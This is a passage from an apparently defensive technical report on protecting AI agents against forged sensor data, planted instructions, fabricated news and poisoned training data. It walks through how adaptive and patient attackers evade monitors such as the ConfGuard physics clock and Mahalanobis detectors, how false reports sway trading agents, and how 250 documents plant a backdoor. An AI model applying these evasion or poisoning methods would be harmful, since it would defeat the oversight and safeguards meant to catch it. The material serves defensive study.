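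Range limits cause few false alarms but miss most careful attacks. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, inserted nine kinds of manipulation, each at four levels of severity, into recordings from a sodium test loop with 143 measurement channels. A limit alarm raised no false alarms and could check eight of the nine manipulations. For a typical one of these, it flagged none of the altered samples at the three milder levels and 10.9% at the most severe.

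A rate limit rejects a reading that differs too much from the one before. To avoid rejecting much good data, the limit for a single cold-store sensor must allow for the fastest real warming plus about three standard deviations of noise. It might be 0.5 + 3 × 0.42, or about 1.8 °C. The average of all five sensors is less noisy, so a limit of 1.1 °C would be enough. If the compressor cannot cool the room any faster than it warms, the same limits apply to falling readings, and an attacker would need at least three rounds to fake a drop in the average from 7 °C to 4 °C. That gives other checks 15 minutes to detect the attack, but the limit does not stop an attacker who changes the readings gradually.

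U.S. IOOS notes two practical difficulties with rate limits. When two successive readings differ too much, the test doesn't show which one is wrong, and it is unclear what to compare the next reading with. If the agent keeps using the last accepted value, it has to widen the limit as that value ages. Otherwise, after one rejection, it can keep rejecting good readings as the room warms up.

Rate limits also miss sensors that stop changing. In Blakely's tests, a detector that measured only how fast each channel changed did no better than chance when the attack added a constant offset, because the differences between successive readings stayed the same. It did slightly worse than chance when the attack froze sensors at a false value, because a frozen sensor changes less than a healthy one. A detector that compared levels instead distinguished the frozen sensors perfectly. The ocean manual checks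 for frozen sensors with a flat-line test, which in its example fails a reading if the last five agree to within 0.05 °C.

Replayed data, meaning genuine earlier readings played back in place of live ones, passes all these tests. None of the four families of detectors that Blakely compared caught it, because the readings were normal when the sensors took them. The timestamps and message numbers in signed readings do catch replays. U.S. IOOS expects real-time checks to miss gradual sensor drift too, in most cases.

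### Comparing sensors

With several sensors, the agent can look for readings that disagree with the rest. Suppose three of five sensors read 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 °C, and an attacker forges readings of 9.0 °C from the other two. The mean is 6.0 °C, which would make the agent cool far too much. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 4.1 °C, and changing the forged readings from 9.0 to 90 °C would not move it. With two forged readings out of five, the median always lies between the lowest and the highest genuine reading.

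With three forged readings of 9.0 °C, however, the median is 9.0 °C, so the median protects the agent only while most of the readings are genuine. It is also a little noisier than the mean. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the median of five cold-store readings has a standard deviation of 0.16 °C, compared with 0.13 °C for the mean. This small increase is worth accepting for protection against up to two forged readings.

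A shared cause can disable most of the sensors even when nobody is attacking. Flight Safety Foundation describes an Airbus A320 that crashed off the coast of France in 2008, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors that measured the angle of the wing to the airflow. After maintenance staff rinsed the plane, water entered at least two of them and later froze, fixing their readings at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, both normal for cruising flight. During a low-speed test, the crew waited for the automatic protection against stalling, but the frozen sensors kept it from triggering. The third sensor still worked and set off a stall warning, but the crew did not recover. To reduce the risk of shared failures, U.S. IOOS recommends that neighbouring sensors use different technology and that staff service them at different times.

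More elaborate comparisons can also miss coordinated changes, such as the gateway attack that lowers all five cold-store readings together. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this can happen on a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Models judged the condition of the rig's parts, and an alarm checked whether the channels were consistent with each other. The alarm flagged 82.8% of random changes to single channels. But in 64.7% of cases where an attacker controlled one to four channels and wanted to change a particular judgement, a small enough change could shift that judgement without affecting the alarm's score.

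The 64.7% figure covers very small changes, so an attacker could not necessarily do serious harm undetected in all those cases. In a separate test on sets of one or two channels with no complete blind spot, attacks designed to avoid the alarm still set it off about half the time. But attackers did not need the defender's exact models. Attacks built with substitute models, some trained on only 10% of the data, kept between about a third and all of their effect.

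Checking the right quantity directly removed blind spots. In a second system, which predicted crop yields from five data sources, six of the 31 possible combinations of compromised sources contained a harmful blind spot. A direct check on fertiliser data reduced this to two, and a further check on planted area reduced it to none. In the cold store, a direct check would compare the gateway's temperature with the reading from the fallback thermostat's own probe.

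### Physical laws

Readings also have to fit what the equipment is doing. Heat leaks into a cold room in proportion to the difference between the outside and inside temperatures, and the compressor has to remove it. When it is 24 °C outside, that difference is 20 °C for a room at 4 °C and 16 °C for a room at 8 °C. If an attacker keeps the reported temperature at 4 °C while the room is really at 8 °C, holding the room steady takes 20% less cooling than the reading implies, and a separate electricity meter would show the compressor using less power than expected. Open doors and warm deliveries could hide a gap of that size on a busy day, so this check works best at night or averaged over many hours.

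Engineers already recommend such checks for industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. Dark Reading's *New Top 20 Secure-Coding List Positions PLCs as Plant 'Bodyguards'* lists 20 secure programming practices for them, including checking that inputs are physically plausible. A check that runs in the controller also still works if someone compromises the agent.

An attacker who knows the physical model can forge data that fits it. Chebolu and colleagues trace this problem to research on electricity grids. Operators estimate the state of a grid from many measurements and look for readings that do not fit the estimate. An attacker who knows the equations can alter several measurements so that they all fit the same false state, leaving the mismatch unchanged. In the cold store, the attacker would have to forge the electricity meter's readings as well as the temperatures.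 The physical check therefore helps most when its extra measurement travels by a separate route.

### Adversarial training and learned detectors

Unlike the checks described so far, adversarial training changes the model itself, by including attacked examples in the training data. At each step of training, the software works out which small changes to the inputs would most mislead the current version of the model, then trains the model to give the correct answer anyway.

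In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, training the network on attacked images cut its error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions, because random changes mostly cancel out and seldom resemble an attack. The improved network still had an average confidence of 81.4% on the images it misread, so users could not have relied on its confidence to spot errors.

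Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, but it cannot help when the readings are false. If all five sensors read 4 °C in a room at 7 °C, a model that handles those inputs correctly will still give the answer for a room at 4 °C.

A learned anomaly detector runs alongside the model. It learns from normal data, scores how unusual each new input is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the inputs normally vary together. Suppose the cold store's temperature swings between 3 °C and 5 °C over a day. Either reading is normal on its own, but if two sensors that normally move together show 3 °C and 5 °C at the same moment, they are nearly five standard deviations apart. Other detectors use a neural network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and flag inputs that the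 network reconstructs poorly.

Detectors that work well in simulation can fail on a real plant. Blakely ran 11 detectors on both a simulated chemical plant and the real sodium loop, setting each to flag 0.1% of normal samples. When the attack made a control loop oscillate, the better of two neural detectors flagged 90% of the altered samples in the simulator but only 1% on the real plant. On the real plant, no neural detector flagged more than 12% of the altered samples for any of the nine manipulations, whereas the best of four simpler statistical methods flagged essentially all of them for seven of the nine. These results may not hold everywhere, because the plant ran steadily almost the whole time and Blakely tested each detector in only one configuration. He expects neural detectors to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change operating mode. A cold store with a steady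 target temperature is more like the plant he tested.

None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker can search for the most harmful input that still scores below the threshold. Suppose the cold-store agent rejects any sensor that differs from the average of the others by more than 1.0 °C. An attacker who can see the other readings can keep a forged one 0.9 °C below their average for as long as necessary. Lowering the threshold reduces the harm but rejects more good data. A detector that raises no false alarms and catches every known attack may still offer little protection, unless something limits the harm that an accepted input can do.

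### ConfGuard's physics clock

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tried to set such a limit in *ConfGuard*. Their system protects an agent that schedules maintenance for aircraft engines. A neural network reads 30 flight cycles of sensor data, called a window, and predicts how many cycles the engine has left. A language model reads this prediction together with passages from maintenance manuals and issues a work order. An attacker can alter the sensor data, plant instructions in the manuals, or do both. The attacker may want to make a healthy engine look as if it needs urgent maintenance (a false alarm) or to hide the state of a failing one (suppression).

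The system starts by putting a margin of error around each prediction, using a method called conformal prediction. The method works for any model, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the steps, shown here with cold-store numbers:

1. Train the forecasting model on one part of the data and set another part aside. Here the second part has 19 cases.
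2. Forecast each of the 19 cases and record the size of the error.
3. Sort the errors. For 90% coverage, take the one at position 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. Say it is 0.8 °C.
4. Add and subtract this error from each new forecast. A forecast of 4.5 °C becomes an interval from 3.7 °C to 5.3 °C.

If the new case comes from the same conditions as the 19 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the 18 smallest is 18 out of 20, so the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even for a bad model, but its intervals are wide. The 90% is an average over cases, so coverage can be lower in rare situations such as a heat wave.

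The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same conditions as the old cases, but a forged input does not. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore don't rely on the interval to contain the true value during an attack. They add a rule from physics, which they call a clock. Over one flight cycle, an engine's remaining life can stay level (the network caps it at 125 cycles) or fall by one cycle, but it cannot rise unless the engine is repaired. A real operator would have to reset the clock after each repair.

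The monitor keeps the last 30 predictions that it accepted for each engine and subtracts the cycles that have passed since each was made. A prediction of 90 cycles made 10 cycles ago becomes 80 now. The monitor compares each new prediction with the median of the 30 updated values. If the new prediction is too far above or below the median, the monitor sends the case to a person and leaves the prediction out of the history. It does the same if the lower end of the interval falls too far below zero.

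The right tolerances depend on how many good predictions the operator is willing to send to people. The team set a target of 5%. It first chose tolerances that 5% of individual windows would exceed, but a version of the monitor with a history of only five predictions then escalated 14% of clean windows. One rejection left the history out of date, which led to more rejections, as with the rate limit in the cold store. The team fixed this by running the monitor over complete records of clean engines and widening the tolerances until the average share of windows escalated stayed below 5%. This takes at least 19 engine records, and the engines in service have to resemble the recorded ones.

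### Results on 10,196 windows

The main test used 10,196 windows from 100 simulated engines. The attacker knew every threshold and could shift a prediction by up to 65 cycles, but got only one attempt, against a history of genuine predictions. With a simple range limit, which checked only that the interval stayed within physical bounds, the attacker could cause a false alarm on 52.9% of healthy windows. The clock reduced this to 4.6%. The attacker could also suppress the alarm on 15.1% of failing windows under the range limit, which accepted a sudden rise in a failing engine's predicted life. The clock reduced this to zero. It sent 2.7% of clean windows to a person.

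The team also compared the clock with three other defences. The fixed attack in the table adds one precomputed pattern to the sensor data. The adaptive attack is designed to stay below each defence's threshold. Both columns give the share of healthy windows on which the attacker caused a false alarm.

| Defence | Clean windows sent to a person | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | |
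| Adversarial training | | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Interval width (escalates when copies of the network disagree) | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis detector | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Physics clock | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector would have looked like the best choice in a test that used only the fixed attack. Its threshold limits how unusual the sensor data can look but doesn't limit how far the prediction can move. The adaptive attacker evaded it on every window tried, with a typical shift of 54 cycles. The clock's threshold applies to the prediction itself, so any forgery it accepts leaves the prediction close to the reference. Adversarial training also slightly reduced accuracy on clean data, raising the typical error from 13.5 to 14.1 cycles.

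The clock did less well on other data. On a second set of simulated engines, with six operating conditions, it cut suppression from 80.8% to 9.9% and false alarms from 22.1% to 3.8%. On data from an air compressor on the Porto metro, it cut false alarms from 99.8% to 10.4%, but suppression fell only from 50.0% to 18.3%, and 7.5% of clean windows went to a person. The metro data contained just two failures, too few to calibrate the monitor properly.

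### Why the decision check alone made sensor attacks worse

The clock can't detect instructions planted in a manual, because they do not affect the prediction. ConfGuard checks the agent's decision separately. Ordinary software uses the interval to work out whether the justified decision is to maintain now, inspect, or take no action, then compares the result with the language model's work order. If they differ, the model gets one more attempt, and after that the case goes to a person.

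In one example, the network predicts a remaining life of 70 cycles, with an interval of 42 to 98, which justifies an inspection. A forged service bulletin leads the model to order an immediate replacement instead, even though the work order still gives the remaining life as 70 cycles. Because that number is correct, only a check of the decision reveals the mismatch.

The paper's rule for urgent maintenance appears to contain an error. As printed, it triggers maintenance only if the whole interval lies below 25 cycles. With the 28-cycle margin used in the tests, this could happen only if the network predicted a negative remaining life. Other calculations in the paper make sense only if maintenance starts when the lower end of the interval drops below 25, so the experiments probably used that version.

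The team tested both checks with the language model Qwen3-14B on 300 cases for each type of attack. In all the configurations below, the model's instructions include the decision rule.

| Configuration | Planted instructions succeed | Sensor attack succeeds | Clean cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 29% | 54% | |
| Physics clock | 26% | 8% | 8% |
| Decision check | 0% | 88% | 0% |
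| Both | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| Both, without a second attempt | 0% | 8% | 46% |

Used alone, the decision check raised the success rate of sensor attacks from 54% to 88%. The forged sensor data led to a false interval that called for urgent maintenance in all 300 cases. Without the check, the language model ordered an inspection as a precaution in 102 of them, which happened to be harmless. The check rejected those inspections because they did not match the interval, and directed the model to the decision that did. It could not detect that the interval was false, so it enforced the attacker's decision. In the cold store, a rule that forces the compressor to follow the reported temperature would have the same flaw.

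Removing the second attempt would avoid most of this harm, but without it 46% of clean cases were sent to a person, because the model often did not follow the decision rule even when there was no attack. Usually it chose an inspection when the rule required a more definite action.

Planted instructions had a 0% success rate because the team counted an attack as successful only if it changed the urgency of the decision, and the software rejects every such change. Instructions to change something else, such as a part number, still succeeded in 16% of cases. Adding a check on where the values in a work order came from reduced this to zero, which is a good reason to combine ConfGuard with the provenance checks from the previous section.

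### Patient attackers

The 4.6% figure assumes a single attempt. An attacker who keeps altering the data can lower each prediction by an amount the clock still accepts. Every accepted prediction enters the history, so the reference gradually moves towards the attacker's goal. This attack caused false alarms on 63.8% of healthy windows, and needed as few as four windows to make an engine with the highest possible prediction appear urgent. Shorter histories were easier to move, with false alarm rates of 86.8% for a history of five predictions and 84.8% for ten.

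The figure is an upper bound because the team assumed the attacker could control the prediction perfectly within the permitted sensor changes. Even so, it is higher than the Mahalanobis detector's 50.4%, so the clock's large lead in the comparison depends on the attacker having only one attempt. Patient suppression is more worrying because it can destroy an engine. Its success rate was 22.1% with every monitor tested and also with no monitor. The rate was no higher because the permitted sensor changes could not raise the network's predictions very far.

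Updating the reference only at inspections reduced patient false alarms from 63.8% to 48.0% when inspections took place every 25 cycles. With inspections every 50 cycles, patient false alarms rose to 65.5%, because the reference became so old that the monitor had to accept a wide range of predictions. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a full solution needs a reference that the attacker cannot change.

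An attacker can also trigger the monitor on purpose. When sensor data was designed to look implausible, the monitor sent 96.1% of cases to a person, which stopped the agent from doing useful work. The team suggests watching for a sudden rise in escalations across all engines, but has not tested this. The checks take about 0.1 milliseconds per decision, compared with roughly 23 seconds for the language model.

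The cold store's fallback thermostat has a probe that an attacker at the gateway cannot change, so it can serve as a reference. During the gateway attack that lowers all five readings by a further 0.1 °C each round, a clock built from accepted readings would not reveal the problem. But after ten rounds the probe would show 5 °C, while the reported average was still 4 °C. If the probe is as noisy as the other sensors, that 1 °C gap is about three standard deviations. The agent could then raise an alarm after 50 minutes, two and a half hours before the room reaches 8 °C. This works only if nobody recalibrates the probe to match the gateway's readings.

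## Checking news, messages and other text for false claims

The cold-store agent can check a temperature reading against physical limits and four other sensors, but it has much less to check a supplier's email against. A false statement that misleads the agent in its current decision is a form of evasion, just like a forged reading, but the attacker only has to send an email or publish an article and doesn't need access to a sensor or a cable.

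Most experiments on this problem use agents that trade shares, because they act on news quickly and their mistakes are easy to measure.

### Why false claims are harder to filter than hidden commands

A filter can look for hidden commands because a delivery notice shouldn't contain orders for the agent. But "The delivery will come on Friday" reads the same whether it is true or false, and the filter can't block all such sentences because the agent's owner wants the agent to use them.

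In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) compared injected instructions with false or slanted market information, using an agent that ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini. The agent read market data and news about one of 15 US stocks, then decided whether to buy, sell or hold. Injected instructions changed its decision in 14% of 3,000 runs, while false or slanted information changed it in 62% of 3,750 runs. Two 30-word reports of trouble with a company's executives changed the decision every time on all 15 stocks. The agent broke none of its rules, which told it to act on news.

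Wang and Saxena argue that no filter can tell false reports from true ones by the text alone. A false report of an arrest can use the same words as a true one, so a filter that blocks the false report also blocks the true one. Text filters do catch careless fakes. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) planted fabricated articles in a news archive used by forecasting programs built on small language models. A filter for unusually predictable wording removed all of the fabricated articles while rejecting 5% of genuine news. When the attacker made the wording more varied, 69% of the fabricated articles got through. Filtering for relevance made things worse because the attacker had written the articles for the question. On a relevance scale from 1 to 6, they scored 5.8 on average, while genuine articles scored 3.4.

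Asking a model whether a text is misleading isn't enough either. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that research agents could adopt false conclusions even from documents that language models had consistently classified as misleading.

### How fabricated news changes decisions

Fabricated news can mislead an agent even when every price it sees is correct. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed one month of real prices for about 100 US stocks to an adaptive agent, which chose its own tools and steps, and a procedural agent, which always went through the same stages of analysis, decision and order. Each started with $5,000. The adaptive agent earned 7.8% without news and 11.6% with genuine news. With fabricated crises and breakthroughs in its feed, it earned 5.3%, less than it earned with no news at all.

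The procedural agent earned 5.8% with the fabricated news. Yan and colleagues conclude that its fixed stages partly protected it, and it did spread its money better, with at most 19% in one stock against 77% for the adaptive agent. But the return is hard to interpret because the paper gives no result for this agent with genuine news, and without an attack it earned only about 0.9% in the other experiments. The fabricated news may have changed its decisions a lot and happened to make money. The experiment also covers only one month and leaves out trading fees, and the paper doesn't identify the language model.

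A test can miss an agent's vulnerability to false reports because of how it presents them. Wang and Saxena put false reports in the feed either as a block explicitly marked as adversarial or as an ordinary headline. They ran each of four models 108 times per version, using 12 reports that had worked well on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how often the agent changed its decision.

| Model | Marked as adversarial | Blended into the feed |
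|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have seemed immune if only the marked version had been tested. The marker may not explain the whole difference, because the blended item also came first in the feed instead of last. Still, real attackers don't label the text they plant, so the blended figures are the right ones to use for planning.

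Newer models make similar mistakes. Wang and Saxena (2026) tested three of them in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, which introduces FARSIGHT, a framework for rating trading agents. Each model held 300 shares in a company and received an unsourced report that the US stock-market regulator was investigating the company. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

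The FARSIGHT study also replayed real hoaxes. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold in only 28% of the replays, and most of its other replies either mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of the replays. It had apparently recognized the original event, which wouldn't help it detect a new hoax. Luna did better on this hoax and on a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, holding its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually because the news needed confirmation. But it sold every time it received a fake company press release.

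It is unclear how much the apparent source of a report matters to these models. With GPT-4o-mini, removing either the named source or the urgent wording from one report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. However, that test used only one stock and five runs per wording. The newer models sold in response to a report that named no source. In Lu and Zhang's tests, fabricated articles had the same effect whether their label named a major news agency or an obscure site.

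Ordinary software therefore has to enforce any rule about sources. Lu and Zhang tried a list of 2,000 permitted publishers. With the list in place, five fabricated articles from unknown publishers moved 14% of forecasts across the 50% line, about as many as random variation did, compared with 74% without the list. Fabricated articles carrying a permitted publisher's name still moved 77%, so such a list works only if senders are authenticated.

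### Counting origins instead of copies

An agent can look for a second source before it acts, as journalists do before they publish. But many news reports are copies of other reports. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because their sample left out most of the archive, including many of the matching copies.

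Copied reports add no evidence that a claim is true. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 20 claims is true and that an outlet is four times as likely to report a claim if it is true than if it is false. The odds start at 1 to 19. One report raises them to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. Three independent reports multiply the starting odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which gives 64 to 19, or 77%. But if two of the outlets print whatever the first one prints, their reports will follow the first whether or not the claim is true, so each multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 17%.

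Language models often count copies of a report as separate evidence. Metales and colleagues gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by either one report or three identical reports from different outlets. In another version, they added a note that the three reports were reprints of one story. The table shows how many of the false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
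|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note reliably, but it still accepted 36% of the claims when the three reports used different wording and the note called them rewrites. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites other research in which models recognised signs of a common origin but did not necessarily use them. These are small or older models, and current ones may do better, but removing copies before giving the reports to any model is safer.

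Metales and colleagues tested this with false claims inserted into real news articles. Software grouped the reports it recognised as copies and showed the model one report from each group. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9%. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

Rewrites are harder to recognise, and comparing wording missed every article that a language model had rewritten. The team therefore also checked how many of the people, places and organisations in a report were absent from an earlier, similar one, because independent reporters usually add some names and plain rewrites add none. With this check, phi4 accepted 14% of lies spread through rewrites, but 34% when the rewrites included invented details. The check also recognised only 17% of ordinary news articles that came from a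 shared source. It can't detect outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other.

### Corroborating a false supplier notice

None of the 15 academic trading agents rated in the FARSIGHT study both recorded where news came from and confirmed it with another source. Wang and Saxena rated the published designs, so a running system may have checks that its paper doesn't mention.

Suppose the cold store receives an email in a cheese supplier's name, claiming that the manufacturer now recommends storing the cheese at 10 °C and that the cold damaged last week's delivery. The email contains no command, but if the agent believes it and raises the target from 4 °C to 10 °C, the room could pass 8 °C within 40 minutes and the stock would start to spoil. The earlier rule that supplier notices may never affect the target temperature would prevent this, but suppose this store handles many products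 and lets suppliers update storage requirements. The agent can then check the email in five steps.

1. Extract the claims. There are three here: the cheese needs 10 °C, the manufacturer recommends this, and the cold damaged last week's delivery. Checking them separately matters because one message can mix true and false claims. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, describes fact-checking systems that divide text in this way. The agent ignores any urgent tone, which is not evidence.

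2. Find the original source. For the recommendation, this is the manufacturer, not the supplier. The agent looks for the manufacturer's storage sheet in its own records and on the manufacturer's website, using an address already on file instead of a link in the email. The sheet gives a range of 2 °C to 5 °C.

3. Count independent origins. Two trade news sites also report the 10 °C recommendation. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) offers a practical rule: trace each report's support back to where it ultimately comes from, and count reports with the same root once. Separate interviews or measurements count separately, while reposts of a press release do not. Both sites here quote the supplier's email, so the claim still has only one origin.

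4. Compare the claims with numerical data. The order records show no cheese delivery last week, so the cold can't have damaged it. This doesn't disprove the new recommendation, but it makes the email much less credible. As with sensor checks, the data must reach the agent by a separate route. In another *TradeTrap* experiment, Yan and colleagues used one compromised tool to falsify both prices and social-media posts, so the two agreed with each other.

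5. Wait, or take a smaller action. The agent keeps the room at 4 °C and asks a member of staff to call the manufacturer on a number already on file. If the evidence had been mixed, it could have raised the target to 5 °C, which the storage sheet allows. From there, the room would still need at least 30 minutes to reach 8 °C if the cooling failed.

Wang and Saxena recommend corroborating claims across separate feeds but did not test this. They tested a weaker form of cross-checking, in which three analyst agents looked at company finances, price patterns and market mood, and an aggregator combined their views before a trading agent decided. This reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 9%. When three analysts debated as equals instead, the rate was still 74%, because the discussion made the false report look like a consensus.

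Adding agents does not necessarily add independent sources. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that honest agents could keep passing on false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left the group. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agents that share a model, a document collection or a tool may also provide much less independent information than their number suggests.

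### When the news is true and urgent

True news often starts with a single source too. A trading agent that always waits for a second source to confirm a story will be late on every genuine scoop, and the price may already have moved by then.

Whether the agent should act on a claim at once or wait depends on how much it could lose either way. If p is the probability that the claim is true, acting at once is better when p times the loss from waiting on a true claim exceeds (1 − p) times the loss from acting on a false one. In the calculation above, p was 17%. Waiting a day might ruin $500 worth of cheese if it does need 10 °C, while acting could spoil $50,000 of other stock if the claim is false. The expected losses are $85 for waiting and $41,500 for acting, so the agent should wait.

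Now suppose an equally doubtful email warns of a power cut in an hour. Cooling the room from 4 °C to 2 °C first would extend the time before the stock spoils from 40 minutes to 60. If the cut is real and lasts 50 minutes, this saves the $50,000 of stock. If the warning is false, it wastes perhaps $20 of electricity. The expected loss is $8,500 if the agent waits and about $17 if it starts cooling, so it should start cooling while someone calls the power company. An attacker could exploit this by sending false warnings every day, so the store also needs a limit on how much extra cooling unconfirmed messages can trigger.

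Reacting quickly to market news may help less than it seems if many agents do it at once. The FARSIGHT study simulated true news that reduced a stock's value by 8%. When 400 agents without safeguards reacted, their selling pushed the price another 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. Their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held the shares. A single agent that sold early could still have gained, so there is still an incentive to trade before confirming the news.

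### When every outlet repeats one false report

In 2025, posts on X claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. According to Market Realist's *Turns out, an AI-generated fake news has the power* (2026), the television network CNBC put the claim in a banner, and the news agency Reuters then reported it, citing CNBC. US stocks surged, then fell back when the White House denied the story.

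An agent that counted outlets would have found several, including a major news agency. Tracing their reports would have led back to one unsourced claim. The link was visible because Reuters credited CNBC. If every outlet had rewritten the story without credit, software could easily have mistaken them for independent sources.

Tracing a claim to its origin doesn't help when the original source has published something false. The 2013 White House report did come from the Associated Press's account. In 2000, a press-release wire sent investors a fake release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena note that checking only the source's name would probably not have caught either one. If someone hacked the cheese manufacturer's website, the storage recommendation there would likewise seem to confirm the false email. The order records, an older storage sheet or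 a phone call might still expose it. If the agent has none of these, it can't tell that the claim is false, and only a limit on its actions can protect the stock.

### Many agents reading the same headline

A false report can do more harm when many agents read it at once. The Emulex and Associated Press hoaxes moved real markets before language-model agents existed. The evidence that such agents could cause a crash comes from a simulation in the FARSIGHT study.

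Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one stock worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, selling or buying as often as a real language model had in the earlier tests. The false report of a regulator's investigation lowered the price by only 0.1% when no agents were present. With 100 agents that behaved like DeepSeek, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs. It fell that far in 30% of runs with 150 agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more, it did so in every run, whichever of the three models the agents followed. Each agent sold all its shares in one order, and the orders arrived faster than other traders could absorb them.

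The simulated stock was thinly traded, so crashing a more heavily traded one would take more agents. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, although those accounts would not all hold the same stock and follow the same model. Timing also matters. When each agent had its own decision interval of 1 to 10 minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still did so in 97%.

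When every agent waited for a second source, the false report had no effect beyond the initial 0.1%. But when the check failed for half of 400 agents, as it might if a second outlet copied the first, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Careful agents would not sell on the false report, but their investors would still see the price fall. Trading halts and position limits outside the model prevented the crashes even when the check failed for half the agents.

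Similarly, a false report of very cheap power could make cold stores that share an electricity price feed start all their compressors at once. To each agent, the low price would look like a normal reason to cool.

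## Keeping poisoned records out of training data, knowledge bases and memory

The false email about storing cheese at 10 °C can mislead the cold-store agent only while the agent is reading it, unless the agent saves the claim. A saved note that this cheese needs 10 °C can mislead the agent at every later delivery, and it lacks the urgent tone that made the email suspicious. Poisoned records can persist in training data, knowledge bases and memory.

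| Place | How a poisoned record enters | When it takes effect | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or feedback data | Through web pages, outside datasets, user ratings or the agent's own log | After the next training run, sometimes only when a trigger appears | Retrain without it, or go back to an older model |
| Knowledge base | Someone adds or edits a document | When a question retrieves the document | Delete the document and rebuild the search index |
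| Memory | The agent writes it, often while reading someone else's text | When a later task retrieves it | Delete the note and everything the agent derived from it |

### How few training records it takes

Training combines all its examples into one set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. Nobody can find a bad example in the weights and delete it, so the defender has to remove it before training or retrain the model without it.

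Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise.

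With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not work.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

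But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that earlier researchers found complex ones, such as writing insecure code, harder to plant. Models with 13 billion weights are small by today's standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Attackers also have to get their documents into the dataset, which Anthropic considers harder than writing enough of them.

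Even so, a defender should estimate how many records an attacker could add, and not assume that a low percentage is safe. The cold-store agent logs 288 rounds of readings a day, or about 105,000 a year. Someone who falsifies the readings for 21 hours adds about 250 false rounds, or 0.2% of the year's log. The figure of 250 comes from language models and may not apply to a small forecasting model, but a share as low as 0.2% is not evidence that the log is safe.

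Poisoned data can also enter through feedback. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, list manipulated feedback, poisoned content and altered operating data as ways to corrupt a running system. If staff rate the cold-store agent's decisions and engineers train on the ratings, one person who keeps approving warm settings can shift what the model learns.

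### When clean data strengthens the poison

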